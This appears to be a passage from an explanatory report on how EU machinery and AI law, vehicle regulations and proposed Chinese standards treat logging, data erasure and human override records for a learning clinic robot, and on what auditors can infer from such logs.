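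Removing a name from an old record in a hash chain breaks every later link. European regulators have faced the same problem with blockchains, which are hash chains that many parties share. The European Data Protection Board published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The 2025 draft's general rule, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data through blockchains*, was to avoid storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The same approach makes sense for a clinic's private log, even though it is not a blockchain.

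The clinic could store names, images and joystick movements in separate files and put only each file's fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting a file leaves the chain intact. The software needs to add a long random number to each file before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 40 staff names and see which one matches. It is still unclear whether the leftover fingerprint counts as personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not saying more about when hashing makes data anonymous. It also notes the Board's view that correcting personal data may sometimes require erasing it, so adding a later record with the right name may not be enough.

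When someone asks for their data to be removed, the clinic should replay the other users' sessions before deleting anything, because the engineer needs the log for the replay. Pathak and Krishna point out that the log and every copy of the policy saved after the person's first session still contain information from that person. The clinic should therefore delete both after the replay, unless a legal retention period requires it to keep some records longer.

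Removal can also make the robot less safe. If the departing nurse taught it to avoid the stairs, the replayed policy may head for them again. Someone should test that policy on the old routes before it runs on the robot, and a colleague may have to repeat the correction. The staircase pin is easier to keep, because the clinic can remove the nurse's name and make another staff member responsible for the rule.

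## What the law requires to be recorded, and what auditors can learn from it

The law requires much less than the full correction record described above. The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets three logging duties for machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. They mainly concern changes to a machine's software and the decisions of its safety systems, and it is unclear whether a nurse's takeover falls under any of them.

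### Three logging duties

| Duty | Contents | Machines | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions | Legitimate or illegitimate interventions in the software, and changes to the software or its configuration | All | None stated |
| Tracing log | Data generated in relation to an intervention, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
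| Decision data | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

Suppose the maker installs a new version of the clinic robot's safety filter in March 2027. The robot must collect evidence of the change, and the tracing log must cover the new version until March 2032. If the filter slows the robot for a patient in April 2027, and the robot counts as self-evolving, the data on that decision must be kept until April 2028.

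The tracing log and the decision data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses therefore give an injured patient, an insurer or the clinic no right to see either record. It is also unclear whether a maker may use the data to improve the robot.

The robot must also be able to list, at any time, the installed software it needs to operate safely, which should include the filter. The duty to collect evidence is broader and covers changes to any installed software. A change of learned policy should therefore be recorded even if the maker leaves the policy off the list, arguing that the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the policy does.

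The manufacturer is responsible for all of this. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the requirements are aimed at manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain. A clinic could take on a manufacturer's duties if it made a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. The change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee, and it must create or increase a risk that calls for new guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable. Retraining the robot with tools the manufacturer supplied for that purpose would probably not qualify.

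### Whether a takeover is an "intervention"

The Regulation doesn't define "intervention". On a narrow reading, the word means updating or tampering with the machine's software or safety hardware. On a broad reading, it also includes an operator stepping in while the robot works.

The wording gives some support to both readings. The duty to collect evidence appears under the heading "Protection against corruption" and refers to interventions "in the software". The five-year period runs from an upload, and a nurse who takes control with a joystick does not upload anything. But the clause on the tracing log omits the words "in the software", and elsewhere the Regulation uses "intervention" in its everyday sense, as in operations that require "operator intervention".

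The people writing EN 50742, the technical standard on protecting machines against corruption, seem to favour the narrow reading. An early description in Genorma's *prEN 50742* lists the tracing-log clause among those the standard would cover. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains that the standard's logging rules are meant to make changes and tampering traceable. Where digital recording isn't reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal is enough. A broken seal can show that someone opened a control cabinet, but it can't record an operator's correction, such as a nurse steering the robot away from the stairs.

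The narrow reading is therefore more likely, and it treats the kinds of correction very differently.

| Event | Evidence of a software change | Five-year log |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse presses stop | No | No |
| A nurse takes over with a joystick | No | No |
| A nurse adds the staircase pin | Probably, as a change of configuration | Unclear |
| A technician changes the 3-metre limit | Yes | Probably |
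| The maker installs a policy trained on the nurse's takeovers | Yes | Probably |

If staff take over 300 times in a year, add 12 pins and receive four new policies, the robot might have to keep evidence of only 16 events, the pins and the new policies. The 300 takeovers would be reflected only in the policies trained on them, and these clauses don't require the maker to note which takeovers were used to train which policy.

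Official guidance has not settled the question. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the December 2025 draft of EN 50742, has separate clauses on types of intervention, the evidence to collect and how long to store it. The standard had reached its final vote by October 2026. It should help when finished, but not with the clinic's side of the matter, because the draft does not address the role of the user. Minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises the European Commission, show that the group that will write the official guide to the Regulation was still being set up in 2025. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which give shared advice to the organisations that certify machines, define neither "intervention" nor "self-evolving".

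The standard should at least make the logs usable. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers will have to explain how to open and interpret them, and document any binary format well enough for a third party to write a converter.

### Which robots are "self-evolving"

The one-year duty applies only to self-evolving machines. That term is undefined, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a machine whose policy the maker trained and then froze.

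Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that the law still applies once training has stopped. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that emerged through training, which is hard to predict whether or not the training continues. This is sensible as a safety argument but less secure as a reading of the law. Intertek refers to research and expert interpretations without naming them, and it sells the assessments that a broad reading would require.

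The Regulation's own text gives some support to the opposite reading. Makers must assess hazards that could arise during the machine's life as "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, and must prevent dangerous changes during its "learning phase". Both phrases suggest a machine that keeps changing after sale. A cautious maker would still treat a frozen policy as covered, since storing a year of data costs little compared with redesigning a robot after an authority disagrees.

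Even on the broad reading, the duty covers only decisions by systems that ensure a *safety function*, such as a scanner that detects people or a filter that caps speed. The filter's decision to slow the clinic robot near the stairs belongs in the log. But if the policy chooses the staircase route and the nurse turns the robot back before the filter acts, there may be no safety-related decision to record.

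### How the Digital Omnibus changed the plan

Until the summer of 2026, the EU's AI Act was going to fill some of these gaps. It has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, including AI that serves as a safety component of a machine. Machine makers objected that they would have to comply with two overlapping laws.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, which lets it amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The original deadline for AI in regulated products such as machinery was a year earlier, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

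In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) described the act as still to come and cautioned that the reform's effect would depend on what the act contained. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, also treats the act as future work. Once the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which they can extend by two more. The Commission would therefore need to adopt it by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

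For more than 18 months after January 2027, makers may be selling robots under the new Regulation without the AI requirements meant to complete it. During that time, they may use AI Act standards to show that their high-risk systems comply. One of these, CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a chapter on record-keeping that includes how to identify which events to log and when to reconsider the list.

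### What the AI Act would have required

The AI Act's logging article, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. This wording suits operator corrections much better than the Machinery Regulation's does. A nurse who stops a robot carrying saline at the top of the stairs has identified a situation in which the robot may present a risk, whether or not anyone changed the software.

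Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the person in charge be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design should also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 19 requires makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system, such as a clinic, must also keep the logs it holds for at least six months, and must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act.

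The delegated act must reflect Article 19 and the articles on logging and oversight. A July summary from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) mentions risk management, documentation and incident reporting but not logging or oversight, although the Omnibus refers to the whole part of the AI Act that contains both. The maker's duty to build a robot that people can override should therefore carry over, but the clinic's duty to put a competent person in charge of it may not, because the act isn't required to reflect Article 26. Competence matters because a person's wrong answer can make the outcome worse, as with the school bus in Austin.

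Many learned policies may fall outside these rules. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and the law also requires an outside body to assess it. For machinery, that requirement covers machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. When such a system is built into a robot, the certifying organisations have agreed to assess only that system, not the complete robot. An assessor might therefore examine the clinic robot's learned person detector but not the policy that picks its route. A maker who puts a conventional safety filter between the policy and the motors can probably keep the policy out of the high-risk category. This is good engineering, but the lightest record-keeping requirements would then apply to the part of the robot that people correct most often.

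### What vehicle regulators collect

Rules for automated vehicles are more developed. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane until they prompt the driver to take over. It requires each car to have a data storage system that records each time the automated system switches on or off. If the driver ended the automated driving, the entry shows whether they used the off switch, steering wheel, brake or accelerator. The storage system also records requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, with the date, time and software version.

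The Machinery Regulation leaves open whether ordinary overrides must be recorded, whereas the rules for automated cars require the car to record them. A similar rule for robots could require an entry for every stop, takeover and nudge. But the car's entries don't include what the automated system was about to do, so an investigator can tell that the driver braked but not whether the car would have braked anyway.

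In the United States, a standing order from the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its most useful feature is that a crash can be reportable if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a person was driving when it happened. Without this window, a system that handed control back one second before every crash would have no crashes to report. A robot regulator could use the same rule, so that if a robot drops a tray ten seconds after a nurse takes over, the drop still counts as an event involving the policy. NHTSA, which amended the order in June 2025, doesn't collect the distance driven under it, so the order's data alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

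California went furthest in counting overrides. Its rules for testing automated cars required companies to file a yearly report of *disengagements*, occasions when the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The reports covered test vehicles but not driverless taxis in commercial service. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing them with reports on more specific events, such as system failures. The proposal seems right, because the old count was very hard to interpret.

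### Why fewer overrides may not mean a better robot

The number of overrides in a log depends on the people as well as the robot:

recorded overrides = errors × share that staff catch + unnecessary overrides

This assumes that every override enters the log. Suppose the clinic robot made 40 errors per 1,000 deliveries last year. Staff caught 30 of them (75%) and also stepped in 10 times when nothing was wrong, so the log had 40 overrides. This year it has 25. The table gives three explanations for the drop that fit equally well.

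| | Errors | Share caught | Overrides in the log | Errors nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| This year, if the robot improved | 20 | 75% | 25 | 5 |
| This year, if staff became less attentive | 40 | 37.5% | 25 | 25 |
| This year, if short nudges no longer count | 40 | 75% | 25 | 10 |

Uncaught errors have halved in the first case and more than doubled in the second, although the headline figure is identical. The third case involves no change in the clinic, only a new line in the definition. A robot that has moved to easier routes would produce the same fall.

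California's definition left room for the third explanation, since each company had to judge whether safety had required the driver to step in. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could therefore report quite different numbers. Comparisons also encourage the wrong habit, because nurses will learn to hesitate before overriding a robot if a manager ranks wards by how rarely they do so.

The override count becomes useful once there is an independent estimate of the share of errors that staff catch, which the staged errors described earlier can provide. If staff respond to 15 of 20 staged errors, as last year's 75% would suggest, the fall to 25 overrides is more likely to reflect a better robot, provided the definition and the routes haven't changed. If they respond to only seven, the robot has probably not improved. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, but it is more useful than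 another year of override counts alone.

### China's proposed humanoid standards

China is planning rules on robot identity and records together. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. It is one of nine planned mandatory standards. Another covers data recording, and the public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

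Under the ethics standard, each humanoid would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. The standard would assign duties to developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. It targets humanoids that work closely with people, for example in elderly care and public services, so it would presumably cover a humanoid nurse's assistant but not the one-armed clinic robot.

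An identifier shows which robot was involved in a spill but not who was responsible, so establishing responsibility will depend largely on what the data-recording standard requires robots to record. The ethics standard would also require robots to delete data within time limits. If those limits are short, robots could delete images an investigator needs, so the two standards will need consistent rules on how long to keep accident data.

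### What an auditor can establish

Suppose the clinic robot spills saline on the stairs in May 2028, and a national authority in the EU requests the maker's logs. The maker had installed a new safety filter in February 2027, and nurses remember several near misses that April.

The authority should be able to find out which versions of the safety software the robot has run and when each was installed. It can check whether anyone changed the 3-metre limit and whether the maker had allowed that change. If the robot counts as self-evolving, the authority can also examine how the filter responded in the minutes before the spill. It could find, for example, that a technician had shrunk the zone around the stairs the day before.

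The near misses are harder to investigate. Data on the filter's decisions in April 2027 may have expired in April 2028, a month before the accident, while the entry for the new version is kept until 2032. The authority would know that the filter changed but could not compare its decisions before and after, unless somebody had kept the old version to test. The log may also contain none of the nurses' takeovers from April 2027 if "intervention" is read narrowly.

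The authority also could not tell from these records whether the policy had proposed the staircase route, whether a nurse had already corrected that mistake, or whether a later update had undone the correction.

An empty log could mean that nobody touched the software or that the logging failed. An auditor can test the logging by making a harmless change, such as altering a label in the configuration, and checking that an entry appears. The requirement that people can correct a self-evolving machine "at all times" also needs a live test. A hundred logged corrections show only that correction was possible on a hundred occasions chosen by staff. An auditor would learn more by trying to correct the robot at random moments, including while it is in a lift, halfway through an action chunk or out of wireless range.

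The statutory logs exist for the authorities, so a clinic that wants answers to the other questions has to arrange for the necessary records before it buys the robot. The purchase contract could require the maker to record every override along with the action the policy had proposed, give the clinic its own copy of these records, and keep each policy version for as long as the robot is in service.
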